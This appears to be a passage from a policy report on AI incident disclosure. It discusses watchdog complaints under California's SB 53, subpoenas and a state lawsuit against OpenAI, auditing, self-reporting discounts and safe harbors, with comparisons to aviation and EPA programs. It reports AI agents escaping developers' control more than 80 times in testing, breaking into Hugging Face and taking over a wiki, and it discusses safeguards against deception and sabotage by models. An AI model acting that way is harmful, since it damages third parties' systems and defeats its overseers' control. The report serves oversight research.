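There is little sign so far that the index has changed how companies report incidents. The earlier edition found that none of the five American developers had a framework for reporting serious incidents. Anthropic has since adopted written procedures, but it designed them to comply with new laws in California and the EU, so those laws probably explain the change better than the index's grade does.

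FLI also campaigns on the issues it grades. It organized a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and one of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether company leaders endorsed that statement. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads the advocacy group Encode. These ties make it easier for a company to dismiss a bad grade, even if the grade is fair.

### The complaints under California's SB 53

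The Midas Project, the AI watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston, has compared developers' published safety frameworks with the documents that accompany new models. Anyone can do this without access to a developer's logs. SB 53 requires large developers to publish these frameworks and follow them, so breaking a commitment in one may violate the law.

The first allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that it was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

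OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said this model lacked that ability, though it acknowledged having no definitive test for it and called its framework's wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, which Forlini (2026) covered in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework in which it promised to give each new model a risk level from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article in Capital, reports that the Midas Project found no such levels for three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6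 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had evaluated the models under an older framework, which the Midas Project says has no separate assessment for loss of control.

Both allegations took little effort to make and were easy for others to check, but nobody with authority has publicly ruled on either. In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It hasn't announced any penalty under SB 53 since. If a court treated each of the three later releases as one violation, the fines could total up to $3 million.

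A complaint like this can show that a developer left out a promised document, but not that it left out an incident, unless its safety framework promises something specific about incidents. Advocacy groups might therefore help by pressing developers to add such promises to their frameworks, for example to notify the owner of any system their agents enter, within three days of the entry. Breaking that promise could then violate SB 53.

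### Subpoenas from attorneys general

State attorneys general can demand information that advocacy groups can only request. At the end of September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to provide evidence. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) extended the inquiry beyond Hugging Face to other cybersecurity incidents and risks, and invited anyone who knew about similar incidents to contact the department.

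Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that Iowa's attorney general was leading a group from 15 states that wanted information about the Hugging Face breach. The FTC was also examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reported that Florida had sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT, and that the state's attorney general later asked a court to stop the company's work on frontier models unless it had third-party oversight.

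On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. It also reveals that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. The two counts may use different definitions, but if they are comparable, the public had heard about less than a quarter of the cases.

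No volunteer, journalist or auditor had published that number. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give him detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. He also objected that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

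The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. A court could count many more violations, since the allegedly misleading statements reached many people. Bonta has also asked the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to take any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more. No court has ruled on these claims or requests.

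Advocacy groups' contribution is unclear. Bonta's investigation began with a breach that Hugging Face and OpenAI had announced themselves, and nothing public shows that a campaign prompted the subpoena. The complaint also cites later incidents that "OpenAI and third parties" identified, so outside investigators did help widen the case.

Campaigners had a clearer effect in 2025, when OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit parent's control of its business. A coalition of nonprofits led by the San Francisco Foundation urged California Attorney General Bonta to intervene. In May, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, and credited conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced further concessions in October, including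 a commitment to prioritize safety.

A year later, critics of the deal published *OpenAI Report Card*, which checked whether the company had kept its commitments. They found, for example, that about six weeks before the deadline it had appointed an additional director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. The campaigners' public arguments and the attorneys general's legal power together changed OpenAI's decision. But OpenAI couldn't hide its restructuring plan, so the episode is better evidence about penalties than about finding incidents.

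### How the groups can get in each other's way

Auditors who depend on a developer's goodwill may hold back findings that would help a regulator. A company can also publicize an audit selectively. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a hiring software company that controlled the publication of an audit it had commissioned from a consulting firm. An advocacy group or regulator that relies on such an audit may be repeating the company's version of the findings.

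Campaigners have the opposite incentive, because alarming claims attract attention and donations. Officials can overstate a case too. Bonta called the Hugging Face breach "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. IBTimes UK points out that the number refers to losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

Advocacy groups that exaggerate their complaints waste regulators' time. Suppose a regulator receives 100 complaints a year, of which 20 are sound, and has enough staff to investigate 20. If it can't tell in advance which are sound, it will investigate about four of the sound ones. If the groups checked their evidence first and filed only 40 complaints, including the same 20 sound ones, the regulator would investigate about ten of them.

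Many regulators have little capacity. Raji and colleagues note that the US Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill proposed in 2022, would have added 75 positions at the FTC because the agency lacked staff for this kind of work.

Outside investigators can also blame the wrong company, since clues such as the agents' names on the German wiki are easy to fake. False accusations harm the accused company and weaken the incentive to disclose. If a developer that discloses everything has a 5% chance of wrongly paying the $60 million penalty for concealment, disclosure costs it $23 million on average instead of $20 million. To deter concealment, outsiders then need a 29% chance of catching a developer that stays silent, up from 25%.

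### When OpenAI subpoenaed its critics

Companies can use subpoenas as well. In 2025, as part of its defense against a lawsuit by co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, the Midas Project, FLI and the San Francisco Foundation.

Calvin said a sheriff's deputy delivered one of these subpoenas to his home while Encode was working on SB 53. He said it demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode refused to provide them. Johnston said the Midas Project later had trouble getting insurance because it had also been subpoenaed.

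OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were working with Musk or other competitors. He added that an organization that takes part in a lawsuit should expect subpoenas. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case, and Musk had donated to FLI years earlier. Encode and the Midas Project both said that Musk didn't fund them.

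The explanation is plausible for questions about Musk's money, but less convincing for requests for messages about a state safety law or for subpoenas to groups that had taken no part in the case. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, publicly expressed discomfort with the subpoenas.

Whatever OpenAI intended, a subpoena burdens a nonprofit with a handful of staff far more than a company with a large legal budget. It can also expose sources, so an employee thinking of telling an advocacy group about an incident has to consider that the developer might later obtain the messages. Journalists often have legal protection for confidential sources, but advocacy groups may not.

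### Connecting the three

Raji and colleagues proposed an independent oversight board that would set standards for AI auditors and check their work, as the PCAOB does for US financial auditors. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that didn't let PCAOB inspectors in. Auditors the inspectors could reach reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more often warned that a client might not survive. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the evidence from Gujarat.

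An AI oversight board could also help outside investigators verify their claims. When researchers find posts on a public website that appear to come from a developer's agents, the board could ask an accredited auditor to compare the time and content of the posts with the developer's logs. The researchers wouldn't need to see the logs or rely on the developer's own account of them.

Raji and colleagues also want legal protection for outside auditors. The 2026 volunteers mostly read public records, which is fairly safe. But researchers who test a developer's model for dangerous behavior may break its terms of service and lose their accounts or face a claim under anti-hacking law. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. There is little direct evidence on how much more researchers would find with better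 protection.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes protected channels for reporting flaws in AI systems. Researchers would use a standard form, companies would promise not to take legal action against those who followed the rules, and a coordination center would pass each report to every developer it might affect.

The evidence comes from ordinary software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given time once a flaw became public. They responded faster when the disclosure came from CERT, an established coordination center, so a recognized channel may add pressure as well as protection. But researchers can demonstrate a software flaw again until somebody fixes it, and they often can't do that with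 a past incident.

Another proposal would let a regulator order an audit after a credible complaint, such as one backed by server logs that other researchers can check. British financial regulators can already require a company to pay for a report by an independent expert, and can choose the expert themselves. Raji and colleagues found that public inspections in other fields often start with a complaint or a sign of high risk, because regulators can't inspect everyone. The Chinese pollution experiment shows that complaints can get regulators to act on evidence they already have.

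The best evidence that inspections themselves change behavior comes from random ones. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson found that random inspections in California reduced injuries by 9.4%. A regulator could inspect companies at random as well as in response to complaints, since complaints direct it to known problems and random inspections reach companies that nobody has complained about.

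If ordered audits raised the chance of confirmation to 90% and the chance of a penalty to 75%, the developer in the example would have an 18% chance of being penalized for concealment, which is below the 25% threshold. Also increasing the number of independent finders from three to six would raise that chance to 32%, but adding the finders without the audits would leave it below the threshold.

Some of these connections may be coming. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, those auditors will have the same conflict of interest as the ones in Gujarat.

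Three bills in Congress would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department and giving the government power to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent organizations to evaluate the models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. These evaluators could report their findings to the government without the developer's permission. But most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

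## Can outside pressure make developers report less?

Government evaluators inside a developer's offices would make it riskier to hide safety incidents, but some kinds of outside pressure also put developers at risk for being honest about them. The California attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI includes the company's own count of more than 80 losses of control. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably advise against keeping such a count.

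If every admission brings lawsuits and bad headlines, a developer can protect itself by searching fewer logs and so finding fewer incidents. It can also tell engineers to discuss incidents by phone, and it can report only those that are bound to come out. Outsiders would then know less than if they had applied no pressure, and other developers wouldn't hear about flaws that their own systems may share. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz quotes Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia. After the Hugging Face breach, Laseter warned that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities because they feared automatic punishment or a shutdown.

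### When honesty gets more expensive

In the earlier example, where disclosure costs $20 million (D) and the extra penalty for silence is $60 million (S), the threshold D/(D + S) is 25%. If lawsuits and headlines double D to $40 million, the threshold rises to 40%. If D falls to $10 million, the threshold drops to 14%.

A developer that puts its chance of exposure at 30% would therefore disclose the incident when D is $20 million and stay silent when D is $40 million. To make it disclose in the $40 million case, outsiders would have to raise S from $60 million to more than $93 million. Public anger is hard to direct this precisely because it tends to hurt companies that confess as well as those that get caught.

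Pressure can also discourage a developer from looking for incidents. Suppose its logs contain one it hasn't noticed. If outsiders find the incident, the developer pays the $20 million but no penalty for silence, because it didn't know. At a 30% chance of exposure, not looking costs $6 million on average, compared with $20 million for finding the incident and disclosing it. Finding it also lets the developer fix the fault before something worse happens, but that benefit would have to be worth more than $14 million to justify the search. Without that benefit, searching would be worthwhile only if a developer that failed to look faced a penalty of about $47 million when outsiders found the incident.

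*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes the same problem with environmental audits. A company can check its own plant more cheaply and effectively than a regulator can, but it may prefer not to, because the regulator could use the findings against it.

### A discount for coming forward

One remedy is to charge companies less if they report themselves. In the model that Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, developed, a regulator checks people with probability p and fines offenders an amount s. Those who report their own offense pay a smaller fine, r, and the regulator doesn't check them. A risk-neutral offender reports if

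r ≤ p × s

With p at 25% and s at $80 million, r can be as high as $20 million. This limit is the same as the disclosure threshold, since a developer caught hiding an incident pays D + S, or $80 million, but here the regulator chooses r.

If r equals p × s, offenders expect to pay the same amount whether or not they report, so the discount doesn't make offending more attractive. The regulator also saves the cost of checking everyone who confesses. A full amnesty would bring in reports too, but it would weaken the incentive to prevent incidents.

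The right discount for confessing depends on the chance of getting caught. At a 10% chance, an offender needs 90% off the full fine, but at a 70% chance, 30% off is enough. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that people should get a large reduction if they confess when the police have little evidence, and a small one if they wait until the police have plenty. By this reasoning, OpenAI would have earned a large discount for reporting the German wiki in June, if it knew then, and hardly any for confirming it in September after Reuters had the story.

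Kaplow and Shavell thought the penalty discounts offered in practice were often too small to make reporting worthwhile. They also pointed out that some offenders underestimate the risk of detection, don't realize they have done anything wrong, or know their own case is unusually hard to detect.

An AI regulator also controls only part of the cost of disclosure. Suppose $5 million of the $20 million is fines and legal costs, and the other $15 million is bad publicity and lost customers. If the government waives the $5 million for developers that report but still charges it to those that get caught, the threshold falls from 25% to about 19% (15/80). Doubling S to $120 million as well would lower it to about 11% (15/140). Leniency for reporting and heavy penalties for hiding therefore work well together, but neither achieves much if hidden incidents are rarely detected. At a 2% chance of exposure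 and the original penalty, silence costs a developer only $1.6 million on average.

### When campaigners attack the companies that speak

Activists can discourage disclosure by focusing their criticism on companies that make claims about themselves. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) gives the example of BP, which often publicized its efforts on climate change and drew more criticism from activists than Exxon, a vocal climate skeptic that made no such claims.

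In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two projects, each of which turns out well with probability g. Its manager learns the result of each project with probability k, and can withhold results but can't lie about them. If the company announces one success and doesn't mention the other project, an activist investigates. If the activist proves that the company hid a failure, the company pays a penalty. The activist doesn't investigate a company that announces nothing.

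Now take a company whose manager knows of one success and one failure. With no activist, it announces the success and hides the failure. If the expected penalty is large enough to rule that out, it has to report both results or neither. It reports both if g is below

1 / (2 − k)

and otherwise says nothing. A company with a good reputation loses little by staying silent, because outsiders assume that most of its unreported results were good. But this depends on how much they think the manager knows. If a company succeeds 80% of the time and k is 50%, the limit is 67%, so it says nothing. If k is 90%, the limit is 91% and the company reports both results, because outsiders would take its silence as a sign that it was hiding something.

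The model supports the objection less than it first appears to. The companies that go silent in the model had been announcing only their successes, so the public loses only good news. Real outsiders can also penalize complete silence, which the activist in the model never does.

The model also supports requiring developers to monitor their agents, because a developer known to have good monitoring can't easily pass off silence as ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell found that companies in the model had no incentive to install better monitoring, and they suggest that governments may need to encourage it.

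In practice, scrutiny has sometimes made companies say more. Lyon and Maxwell cite research finding that after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, the major oil companies doubled, on average, the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues, though longer coverage isn't necessarily more candid. OpenAI also disclosed more incidents after the wiki story, when it was under the most pressure.

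### Companies that reported their own pollution

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy that reduces or waives penalties for a company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and, in most cases, corrects it within 60 days. According to the National Law Review, more than 10,000 organizations have used the policy at nearly 28,000 facilities.

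Most of the violations that companies reported themselves were minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that over 90% concerned reporting or recordkeeping. Compared with violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement, they were more likely to involve paperwork and less likely to involve emissions. Part of the difference arises because the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. But a company could also report small violations to look cooperative while concealing large ones. An AI developer could similarly fill a voluntary register with minor incidents, such as agents ignoring harmless instructions, while leaving out serious ones.

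*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and polluted less. Regulators shifted enforcement away from these companies, apparently with good reason.

An earlier version of the research, which Short (2008) summarized under the same title, was less encouraging. It measured accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic chemicals. These became less common at facilities that had reported themselves, but the decline was statistically significant only at those with clean records. Regulators closely watched the facilities with worse records, but there was no evidence that those facilities improved. In both versions, companies chose whether to report, so some of those that improved might have done so anyway.

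The EPA didn't promise fewer inspections to companies that reported themselves. Toffel and Short spoke to one inspector who would be less suspicious of such a company and another who would be more suspicious, reasoning that a mistake in one area probably meant mistakes in others. A company that expects more suspicion has less reason to report itself.

The evidence that inspections produce more reports is mixed. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (2007), an early draft, reviews studies in which companies reported their own violations when they feared getting caught, but at least one analysis of the Audit Policy found no sign that inspections or enforcement increased its use. Inspections seem to help companies keep their promises afterwards. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes Short's research on hundreds of industrial facilities, which found that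 watching companies that had promised to police themselves worked better than warning them.

### Why pilots report and most railroads don't

People who want AI companies to report safety incidents voluntarily often point to US aviation. Since 1975, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received over 2 million reports from pilots and others, according to Wei and Heim. NASA removes identifying details from each report. With some exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't use the reports to punish anyone.

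TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) explains that the FAA waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person responsible reports it within ten days. Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders don't qualify. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, who can use it as proof of filing. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake therefore has a good reason to report it.

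Two million reports show that people will use such a system, but they don't show whether the immunity persuaded them or how many incidents they left out. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by US government auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program to evaluate the system's effectiveness. Wei and Heim give an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems were capturing about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Few people would blame a pilot for hitting a bird, though, so reporting may be less complete for incidents where the reporter could be at fault.

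The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers may be just as hard to recruit, because they compete closely and are reluctant to share technical details. Labor unions also help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, but the AI industry has hardly any unions.

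Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine industries, including nuclear power, medicine, dams and pesticides. They found that a single system rarely succeeds at both learning from incidents and punishing those responsible, because fear of fines discourages voluntary reports. Separate systems can avoid this conflict. Regulators generally run the compulsory systems for severe incidents. Near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, and researchers agree that these systems shouldn't punish people who report themselves.

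Legal requirements also produce reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database came from device manufacturers that were required to submit them. They also cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Consumers filed those complaints, so companies couldn't lower the number by reporting less.

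However, the wording of the breach laws mattered. When the laws exempted encrypted data, companies didn't report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

### What a safe harbor for AI should cover

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports from AI developers, alongside a legal duty to report near misses. A safe harbor reduces or removes penalties for those who report in good faith. Testing this approach first seems sensible because nearly the same design worked well in aviation but poorly on the railroads.

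Kolt and colleagues propose protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting system, and punishing those that misreport deliberately or negligently. In a voluntary system, developers could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. A developer that withheld an incident would risk losing money it had already paid.

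The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues against a blanket safe harbor because developers' liability for severe harms gives force to their other duties. The aviation and EPA rules also have limits, and an AI version could borrow from both.

| | Aviation | EPA Audit Policy | A possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 10 days | 21 days after discovery | A first notice within days, with details later |
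| Serious harm | Accidents excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Deliberate wrongdoing | Excluded | Only a loose assurance against prosecution | Excluded, along with false answers and destroyed records |
| Repeated violations | Repeat offenders excluded | Similar recent violations excluded | Excluded if the developer hadn't made promised repairs |

The repair condition matters because a strict rule against repetition would deny protection in too many cases. Agents from one model can make the same mistake on many websites before anyone notices, and a developer that lost its protection after the first report would have no reason to file a second.

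The EPA also withholds its full discount when a company finds a violation through monitoring that the law already requires. If a new law required AI developers to monitor their agents' logs, copying this condition would deny them the full discount for most of the incidents they found.

A safe harbor shouldn't take anything away from victims, so the developer would still have to tell the owner of any system its agents entered and pay for the damage. To keep companies from writing less down, the law could bar lawyers from using the text of an incident report to prove fault, while still letting them demand the logs. Engineers could then describe a failure frankly, and the company couldn't hide the facts by putting them in a protected report.

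A developer should also have to report every qualifying incident, because companies that can choose what to report will report selectively. Lyon and Maxwell describe a US program that let electric utilities report greenhouse gas reductions from individual projects. Between 1995 and 2003, participating utilities reported reductions even though their total emissions rose, while utilities outside the program cut theirs.

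A regulator could test a pilot of the safe harbor by repeating the comparison with website owners' logs suggested earlier. If, for example, developers reported 40% of the incidents found in those logs before the safe harbor began and 70% afterward, they would probably have become more candid about incidents that affected outsiders. A rise in the total number of reports would be weaker evidence, since agents might be misbehaving more.

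SAFE, a voluntary reporting framework for AI agents, gave companies no formal legal protection for disclosing incidents as of August 2026, according to TinyFish. More than 120 organizations support the framework, which lists nine kinds of evidence that companies should preserve after an incident. It is separate from the SAFE AI Act in Congress.

### Telling the regulator but not the public

In the earlier example, bad publicity and lost customers made up $15 million of the $20 million cost of disclosure. Staying silent would cost a developer with a 10% chance of exposure $8 million on average. It wouldn't report publicly even if the government waived the other $5 million, because it would still lose $15 million. But it would report confidentially and pay the $5 million if it thought the chance of a leak was below 20%. Confidentiality can therefore encourage reporting more than immunity from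 fines does.

Anonymity is harder to guarantee in AI than in aviation because there are so few frontier developers. Removing the company's name from a report about agents that broke into an AI platform wouldn't keep the company anonymous for long.

Secrecy also prevents customers from choosing a safer developer and outside researchers from looking for similar cases, as they did after finding the German wiki. It makes the public depend on regulators, who, Wei and Heim note, sometimes avoid asking for incident reports that could reflect badly on them. Agencies without regulatory duties, they add, tend to face less of this pressure.

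Developers can also share information privately with one another. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share exploitable flaws, threats of unauthorized access to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement's details are unclear, and an AI agent taking over someone's wiki doesn't obviously fit any of these categories.

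A public channel can make up for some of what confidential reporting keeps hidden. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, lists citizen reporting as one type of incident reporting, in which the public, journalists and watchdog groups submit reports. A regulator could also compare these reports with what developers had told it in private.

Publishing every report after a delay would bring back most of the $15 million cost, giving developers a reason to stay silent again. A better compromise would be to publish incidents that reached someone else's system, but only totals for near misses that stayed inside a developer's own systems. The developer gives up less secrecy when an incident reaches someone else's system, because that system's owner can announce it anyway.
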